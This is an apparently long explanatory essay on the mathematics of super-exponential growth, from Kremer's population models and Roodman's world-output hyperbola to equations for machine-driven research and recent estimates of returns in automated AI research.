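In a pessimistic case where λ and β are both 1, a fixed research staff would add the same absolute amount to technology every year. But with s at one third, the population still has a growth exponent of 1.67 and heads for a vertical asymptote. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a comment on later work, makes the same point that growth can be super-exponential even when ideas get harder to find, if more output leads to more people.

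### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates that begin in 1,000,000 BC, when perhaps 125,000 toolmaking ancestors of modern humans were alive. There were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990.

The growth rate of the human population rose enormously. From 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, the population grew by less than 0.00073% a year, which means it took more than 90,000 years to double. It doubled about every 1,900 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 950 years from then until 1600. In the 1960s it was growing fast enough to double in 34 years.

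If technology had advanced at a constant percentage rate, population size would not have predicted how fast the population was about to grow. Kremer found that population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. His fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he estimated the growth exponent from the data instead of fixing it, he got values between about 1.9 and 2.4, although he warned against reading much into them.

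A rising growth rate doesn't show that population was the cause, since anything else that accelerated over the same period could also explain it. Kremer's second test avoids this problem by comparing places instead of dates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster. The table shows where the regions stood around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, along with the densities Kremer's model implies when set to match the Old World.

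| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions in the table would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of lining up by size.

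This is good evidence that population size matters. It is weaker evidence for the hyperbola, since the model's figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. The comparison also covers only a handful of regions, and a larger landmass may have offered better crops and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors.

### World output and the year 2047

David Roodman repeated the exercise for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought output was a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research among other causes, and described it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and a plainer companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when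 4 million people lived on $400 a year each and total output was $1.6 billion, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion.

Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through such data. Roodman wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects persist for centuries, so he borrowed methods that financial economists use for share prices. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = c · Y^B + d + random shock,

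where Y is world output, and c, B and d are constants that he estimates from the record. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. He estimated it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55, so each doubling of output multiplies this part of the growth rate by about 1.46.

He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the fitted equation. In one of those he shows, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, and in others it is still finite in AD 5000. The real record stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

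Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it made almost no difference. He doesn't take 2047 as a forecast, because infinite output would break the laws of physics. The 16-year range also assumes that the equation has the right form, which is the most doubtful part. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. The economy might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

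He also argues that steady growth is the assumption that needs defending, though economists tend to treat it as normal and explosive growth as absurd. In the standard models, growth is steady only if the modeller makes some input grow at a fixed rate. Once every input depends on output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. This is a fair point about the models, but it shows only that acceleration is easy to explain, not whether it followed a hyperbola.

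### One hyperbola or a few exponentials

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) instead treated much the same history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. The three main modes are hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of roughly 220,000, 900 and 6 years. The six-year figure is shorter than any doubling of world output so far because Hanson treats the shift from farming to industry as incomplete.

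As Roodman describes the model, total output is a sum of exponential growth modes that were all present from the start, though the faster ones began too small to notice. The overall growth rate is an average of the modes' rates, weighted by each mode's share of output. It climbs while a faster mode takes over and levels off once that mode dominates. With any fixed number of modes, growth ends up exponential, so it isn't super-exponential in the strict sense. Hanson expects another mode, with a doubling time measured in days, but only an endless series of ever faster modes would lead to a singularity.

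Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has objected that the early data are too weak to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or a few separate exponentials. Kremer's own appendix supports this objection, because the population estimates it lists vary widely. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million, while another gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates range from 133 million to 300 million. McEvedy and Jones, who compiled the main source, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for the early figures.

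The studies are also less independent than they look. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population figures from Kremer. Hanson used an output series that DeLong had built largely from the same population estimates. For the period before modern statistics, DeLong estimated income per person from the rate of population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. The early output figures are therefore partly derived from the population figures, so their agreement with a population model isn't independent confirmation.

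Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors should hide the link he found between larger populations and faster growth. If a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, which links small populations with rapid growth. He also argued that McEvedy and Jones had not shaped their figures to fit his theory, since they believed that population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off. He found the link well before industrialisation, by 4000 BC in most of his tests.

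His table nevertheless contains a 2,000-year stretch that fits Hanson better. Between 1000 BC and AD 1000, the population rose from 50 million to 265 million. If growth had been hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, the growth rate would have risen about fivefold. Instead it fell from 0.14% a year at the beginning to 0.09% at the end, and reached zero in between. On average, the population doubled about every 830 years, close to the pace of Hanson's farming mode.

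Roodman also found evidence of a break. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated later growth. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past, which is hard to reconcile with a single smooth law.

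Growth can accelerate smoothly without ever becoming infinite. In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, population and technology also drive each other, but the solutions are double exponentials, like Kurzweil's curve, and never reach infinity. The evidence that growth sped up over the past ten thousand years is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve, including those that become infinite.

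### Why births broke the loop

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that only deliberate control could stop the rise in population, and discussed heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Growth slowed for a different reason. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Kremer's full model explains how this can happen without famine or disaster. His simple version assumes that population adjusts at once to whatever the land can feed. But people can have only so many children, so as technology advances faster, births can't keep up and income per person rises. Rising income at first means more surviving children, but beyond a certain level it means fewer, partly because time spent raising children costs more in lost wages and partly because parents spend more on educating each child. Past that level, further inventions make people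 richer without increasing the population. Demographers call this fall in birth rates the *demographic transition*.

After that, better technology no longer brings a proportionally larger supply of inventors, so Kremer's mechanism for super-exponential growth stops working. AI systems that do research might restore it, because output could then buy more researchers directly. Without this mechanism, his model behaves like Jones's, with exponential growth only while the population grows at a constant rate.

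Some theorists think the feedback loop between population and technology continues in a different form. According to Sandberg, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen sees the fall in births as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each one. Better-educated people might then advance technology as larger populations once did. This may help explain why income kept growing after population growth slowed, but a feedback loop as strong as the old one should have made income grow faster and faster.

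Growth in the richest countries hasn't lastingly accelerated. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman finds this steadiness puzzling, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and on Jones's account progress depends on population growth. A rise in the share of people doing research may partly explain the steadiness, though that share can't rise forever. Bloom and colleagues report that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, far more than the population.

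Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poorer countries have been catching up, but it still doesn't follow the hyperbola. If output had followed the line Roodman draws towards 2047, it would have grown by nearly 5% a year between 2000 and 2019. It actually grew by about 3.7%. All four of his data points since 1990 fall below what the model predicts from the earlier data.

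Roodman doesn't rule out that recent steady growth is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration. Kremer's table shows at least one such interruption. Growth didn't clearly accelerate in the two thousand years after 1000 BC, but it later became much faster. The longer growth stays steady, though, the less useful the old hyperbola is for predicting when it might speed up again.

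## How could intelligent machines make progress super-exponential?

Falling birth rates broke the old feedback loop between technology and the supply of inventors, but a machine that could do research would be an inventor that people could manufacture. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

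Good described a loop in which machines design better machines, but he didn't specify how much better each would be or how long each design would take, so his argument doesn't imply a particular growth law. If each machine adds half as much ability as the one before, the total approaches a ceiling. If each is 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, ability grows exponentially. Super-exponential growth requires the percentage gains to keep rising or the design times to keep shrinking.

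The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill part of this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. As evidence, he compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Even if the thesis is true, equal percentage gains produce only exponential growth unless the time between generations also shrinks.

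### Two years, one year, six months

In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky gave a reason why intelligent machines might make progress super-exponential. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening steps of the argument. Computing speed doubles every two years, which means every two years of engineers' work. If the engineers are AI programs, it doubles every "two subjective years", or two years as the programs experience them. Programs running on computers that are twice as fast get through those two years in one calendar year.

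| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers | Work required, in their own time | Calendar time | Completed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | year 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 years | 1 year | year 3 |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 years | 6 months | year 3.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 2 years | 3 months | year 3.75 |
| 10th | 512 | 2 years | 1.4 days | year 3.996 |

The calendar times add up to S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. At the end of each doubling, computing speed lies exactly on the curve 4/(4 − t), a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2.

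If AI researchers work at a constant speed, computing speed V grows exponentially, following dV/dt = kV. If their speed rises in proportion to V, the equation becomes dV/dt = kV², and V becomes infinite in a finite time on the human calendar. By the researchers' own clock, each doubling still takes two years of work, and V never becomes infinite. The decisive premise is that research speeds up in proportion to computing, because replacing people with machines that work at a fixed human pace would leave growth exponential. The argument also assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the last.

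In *Re: Singularity*, a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) offered the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast, and said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still considered it pessimistic, because the machines in it become faster but never more intelligent. A year later, in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked whether he had been the first to suggest that the process might go to infinity.

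He hadn't. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already derived an "infinity point" from two equations. He used c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the machines are first able to match the whole human community:

dc/dt = R · x

(dx/dt)/x = A · c

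R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and Solomonoff set the constant A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. The second equation is Romer's assumption applied to computers, so a fixed community produces exponential progress. In the first, a constant budget buys more new researchers every year because computing keeps getting cheaper. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

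As c grows, the c² term dominates and c becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at starting prices would buy a second community as large as the first (R = 1), c becomes infinite in roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Growth in Solomonoff's model is even faster than in Kurzweil's equations, where it accelerated because spending rose, although Solomonoff's spending never rises.

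Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community. They would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty more years of falling prices. If the software existed, spending $10 million a year from that point would lead to infinity in 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, though he thought at least a hundredfold growth in those years very likely. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. It had done so only through radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

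### Hardware need not improve exponentially

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the loop can run away on a much weaker assumption. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He started with V = exp(W), so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. A better sorting algorithm, for example, multiplies the benefit of a better circuit. People working at a steady pace add to knowledge at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1, and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, dW/dt = V and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers contribute more and more:

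dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1),

with time counted so that the singularity falls at t = 0.

For most of its history, this curve looks like an ordinary exponential. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the singularity, speed is less than 1% above what people alone would have produced. The machines' contribution does not match the human one until two years before the singularity, when the growth rate has only doubled.

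Moravec thought V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened the link between knowledge (W) and speed (V), expecting the singularity to disappear, and was surprised that it remained even when speed was only the square of knowledge. With V = W², people working alone at a steady pace would make speed grow as t², far more slowly than Moore's law. Once computers also contribute, dW/dt = 1 + W², so W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t is about 1.57. The growth slowed to an exponential only when he made speed proportional to knowledge.

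Ord restates the finding in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose every generation takes the same amount of research and the first takes two years. If the generations run at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. The total time grows without limit as generations are added, although the thousandth is finished after about 15 years. If the speeds are instead 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, less than 3 months and about 6 weeks, and the infinite series takes 3.3 years in total.

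Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between the two outcomes. He found growth faster than exponential that never became infinite:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1).

Here the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x, so x grows as a double exponential. When Moravec squared the bracketed term, the solution again had a singularity.

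### Returns on reinvested thinking

These equations make researchers faster or more numerous but not more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) finds the same omission in Hanson's model of an economy run by software copies of human brains. That economy might double every few months, yet nobody in it is smarter than a person or can invent something smarter. He thinks the central question is how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI system can use its ability to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and the return is the additional ability it gains.

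He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to k new neutrons on average. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because its growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce growth more than a thousand times as fast if the cycle is shorter.

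Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI:

- *Fizzle* (k below 1). Exponentially more computing power buys only linear gains in performance, so each round of reinvestment adds less than the last. Even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- *Combustion* (k slightly above 1). AI behaves like the human economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Machines gradually take over a larger share of the work, and growth moves to a faster exponential.
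- *Explosion* (k far above 1, with short cycles). A system rewrites its own software or takes over existing hardware, and gains enough ability to build better hardware before the easy improvements run out.

The reactor analogy doesn't establish super-exponential growth, and Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy. A reaction with a constant k and a constant cycle time grows exponentially, however violent it is. Growth becomes super-exponential only if k keeps rising or the cycle keeps shortening. An AI system might do both, since better algorithms could raise k and faster processors could shorten the cycle, but Yudkowsky leaves open how large these effects would be.

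Yudkowsky bases his case for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also argues that steady economic growth is a poor guide to AI, because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. This is a good reason not to treat the human record as a ceiling, but it does not show how large the returns would be for a system that could rebuild its own mind. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns it assumes so that others could test them against history.

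### Objections to the loop itself

Felten's Princeton CITP post held that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially, which would rule out the loop. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on nanotechnology and AI, gives a reason for such a rule in Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust*. He argues that nearly every real mechanism of growth is exponential, and that where growth looks faster, something outside is adding to the total. He expected this to happen in AI once systems became useful enough to attract heavy investment from mainstream investors. A shift between exponentials, as in Hanson's growth modes, would also look super-exponential while it lasted. Hall's main examples of super-exponential curves are market bubbles, which end in crashes.

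Bubbles are an odd example for his case, though. A rising price attracts buyers, who push it higher, so the feedback is inside the market even if the money comes from elsewhere. Bubbles are evidence that super-exponential growth is fragile, but not that it lacks a mechanism. Solomonoff's equations are a more direct counterexample to the general rule. In them, a fixed staff makes exponential progress, and a fixed budget buys more as prices fall. Both links are ordinary, but growth becomes faster than exponential because each feeds the other. Christiano pointed out to Felten that population and technology reinforced each other in a similar way for much of history. He agreed that growth rates can't rise for ever, but asked whether they still had room to reach 10% or 100% a year.

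Thorstad makes a more specific objection, using the fishing-out effect to challenge the premise that every doubling takes the same work. He argues that the effect comes from the problem, not the researcher, so replacing people with machines doesn't remove it. He applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), which assumes that a constant design effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. In the model, growth becomes hyperbolic once the system supplies the design effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. But the effort was never constant, since chip research alone came to need 18 times as many researchers.

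Moravec's first readers had similar doubts. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list post, quotes Hal Finney's objection that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating ever more computers would waste effort. The post adds that people who write such equations are trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

The best reply is that increasing difficulty stops the loop only if it outpaces the researchers' gain in speed. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over roughly twenty doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. With that correction, Yudkowsky's series becomes 2 years, 1.15 years, 8 months and so on, and its sum rises only from 4 years to 4.7. To prevent acceleration, each doubling would have to take at least twice as much research as the last. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide figures do imply an increase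 that steep. The objection is therefore strong against a loop that depends on technology as a whole, but much weaker against one that depends only on chips.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing brings proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Felten found that exponential growth in computing power brought linear gains in chess, and Thorstad reports the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

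This objection is stronger against Good's version than against Yudkowsky's series. A computer that is twice as fast can run the same program twice as fast, even if the program is no cleverer. Solomonoff even suspected, though he had no measurements to support it, that a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would be much more than n times as productive. His reason was that the machine's parts could share all their information, while human colleagues have to talk.

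Even logarithmic gains would not by themselves stop the acceleration. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of research ability, and the growth rate of computing power is proportional to that ability. This is Moravec's equation with the logarithm, in which computing power grows as a double exponential and ability grows exponentially. (Felten's much slower t · log t came from applying the logarithm to the absolute speed of improvement instead of the percentage rate.)

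The two objections are much more damaging together. If ability follows Moravec's 1 + log x and each doubling also takes 15% more research than the last, the doubling time falls from two years to about 11 months by the seventh doubling, then lengthens to two years again by the twentieth. Difficulty compounds, so it eventually overtakes ability, which rises by only a fixed amount with each doubling. A defender of the loop therefore has to answer at least one of the objections, preferably with data about AI research instead of chips.

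### Objections to how long it lasts

Bottlenecks limit a speed-up without preventing it. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. If a tenth of the original two years in the series is fixed by something like building a factory, the doublings take 2 years, 1.1 years, 8 months, 5 months and so on, but never less than 2.4 months. The asymptote disappears, and growth approaches an exponential ten times as fast as the old one.

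Such growth isn't strictly super-exponential, though computing speed would still rise a thousandfold every two years. A true singularity would require every step to speed up without limit, and none of the early models shows that this is possible. They rest on the assumption that only research takes time.

Thorstad's other reason to expect a slowdown is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are harder to keep from overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Better software can avoid some of these limits, but he warns that researchers have worked on basic algorithms for so long that some may already be close to the best possible.

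Solomonoff accepted from the start that progress would not actually become infinite. Sandberg criticises growth theorists who go further and reject any equation that would reach infinity, a rule that leaves p = 1 as the only acceptable exponent. He sees no reason why an abstract model must hold for all time to be useful for the near future.

How much a limit matters depends on how soon it takes effect. Thorstad notes that some advocates of the singularity have in mind machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings. These would take twenty years at a steady two years each, but slightly less than four years in Yudkowsky's series. A limit that took effect after the tenth doubling would prevent infinite speed but not a thousandfold gain in speed. Thorstad's evidence about chess and weather prediction suggests that this would not amount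 to a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

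## When do models of automated AI research predict super-exponential growth?

The early equations for the loop were based on evidence from chips, because there was little AI research to measure. Recent models instead apply Jones's growth equation to AI software, which includes the algorithms, training data and code that determine how much an AI system can do on given hardware. A company that finds a better algorithm can use it in its research almost at once, while a better chip may need a new factory first. Better software might therefore cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed.

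*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that preliminary evidence makes such an explosion possible. Its 22 authors include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, and if they cost no more to run than today's, a leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A larger workforce would speed up research, but progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

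### Where the threshold comes from

Jones wrote his equation for whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

In models of automated research, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work done per unit of computing power. L is still research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ determines how much extra labour speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes discoveries come only 1.4 times as fast.

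The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, efficiency's percentage growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

Now let AI systems do all the research. If C is the computing power that runs them, then

L = C · A,

because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

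dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

With computing power fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p with a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is super-exponential when p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this condition using the *returns ratio*, r = λ/β. Growth is super-exponential if r is above 1, exponential if r is 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1.

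A single doubling shows why. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, and the speed of discovery rises by a factor of 2^λ. But the next percentage gain has become 2^β times as hard. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), as in these examples:

| λ | β | Returns ratio r | Growth exponent p | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
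| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | halves it |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | lowers it by 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | raises it by 19% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | raises it by 41% |

The last two rows have the same returns ratio r but different growth exponents. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution decades earlier, for hardware. He also points out that every AI researcher in the model stays as able as a person and only their number grows, so the model isn't really about intelligence, and he calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

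### What happens below the threshold

When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, which Chan and colleagues describe as progress fading, but the software can still improve a great deal. In the second row of the table, r is 0.8. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, it grows 77-fold in 45 months, compared with 1,024-fold under steady exponential growth.

Hardware doesn't stand still in practice either. If the computing power available to AI researchers grows at c per cent a year and r is below 1, the growth rate of software settles at

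r · c / (1 − r).

When r is 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as computing power. This growth is still exponential, but it could be very fast.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the threshold to several fields of research that improve one another. In their model, automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas through two feedback loops: advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. So if r for software is below 1, software alone can't produce super-exponential growth, but software, chips and investment together still could.

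### A worked case that reaches infinity in 17 months

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper gives central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, according to Li and colleagues, who use them in their own calculations. They imply a returns ratio of about 1.39 and a growth exponent of 1.39. Li and colleagues start the model at a growth rate that would double efficiency every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The solution of the equation is then

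A(t) = (1 − t/16.65)^(−1/0.39),

where t is in months and A starts at 1. It becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The next table follows the curve on the way there.

| Gain in software efficiency | Time since the start | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 months | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 2-fold | 3.9 months | 1.3 | 3.4 months |
| 8-fold | 9.2 months | 2.2 | 2.0 months |
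| 32-fold | 12.3 months | 3.9 | 1.2 months |
| 1,024-fold | 15.5 months | 15 | 9 days |
| 1,048,576-fold | 16.6 months | 223 | 15 hours |

At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the 1,024-fold gain would take 45 months. Here it takes under 16, and the next 1,024-fold gain takes about one more month.

The first doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5 because growth is already accelerating during it. If "a doubling time of 4.5 months" instead means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 19.0 months, more than two months later than under the first definition.

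According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues don't predict that software will become infinitely efficient, and take the infinity to mean that the equation has stopped working by that date. Their main claim is about the period before that. They calculate that, with r at the estimated levels and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. On a hyperbola, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the time to the singularity is left, which is at 15 months in the table's version and 17 months in the other.

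The tenfold speed-up requires the equation to hold while software efficiency grows about 370-fold. The value of r doesn't determine whether that much improvement is possible on fixed hardware.

Because real research also doesn't advance along a smooth curve, Li and colleagues replaced the curve with separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as the software improves. Their model still always reaches infinity if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, but the date is uncertain even when λ and β are known exactly. If every idea improves the software by 1%, nine in ten simulated explosions happen between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If every idea doubles the software's efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They present these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

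### How λ can exceed 1

The worked case uses a λ of 1.40, which violates Jones's rule that λ is at most 1. At that value, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6.

If we lower λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, r becomes 0.99 and the model no longer predicts an explosion.

One way to exceed the cap is to count improvements in researchers' quality as added labour. The cap applies to the number of equally able researchers, but better software may make each AI researcher faster or more capable as well as allowing more copies. Suppose doubling software efficiency is worth as much as quadrupling the number of researchers, so that labour grows as A². If λ for headcount is 0.7, which respects the cap, the combined exponent on A is 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. An exponent of 1.4 could thus describe AI researchers that improve in quality as well as number, without implying increasing returns from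 adding identical researchers.

This explanation makes the problem one of measurement, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth. It also uses A to represent more than efficiency, which is all A was meant to measure in the model.

The other, statistical reason is that when research labour and software both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not each value. A λ of 1.00 with a β of 0.72 would fit as well as 1.40 with 1.01. On this view, lowering λ without also lowering β is a mistake, because the two values would no longer fit the data. Lowering both slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. The growth exponent falls from 1.39 to 1.28, and from the same starting growth rate the curve becomes infinite after 23 months instead of 17.

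Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so a much larger or faster workforce could presumably speed it up. The first claim is plausible, since a company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would have computers standing idle. But the second doesn't quite follow from it, because ten times as many researchers might have to wait for the same computers.

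### How researchers estimate r

Researchers have to estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. When research labour grows at a rate n, Jones's long-run growth rate is λn/β, which equals r times n. The returns ratio, r, is therefore the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubled three times while efficiency doubled four times, r is about 1.33.

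An r above 1 means that software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Once software supplies that effort, each doubling of effort leads to more than one further doubling, which is why the threshold is r = 1.

Several groups have applied equations of this kind to AI. Ord's recent examples include work by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Eth and Davidson consider systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing and refining the result. Forethought, which published their work, says the evidence suggests that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

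Chan and colleagues take their range for r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI in November 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared these counts with estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

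All three central values are above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the whole 90% interval lies above 1, so the probability of increasing returns in that field is at least 95% under this method. Across the three fields, however, the range of estimates includes values below 1. The intervals also cover only the errors that the method allows for, so they are no more reliable than the assumption that published papers measure research effort.

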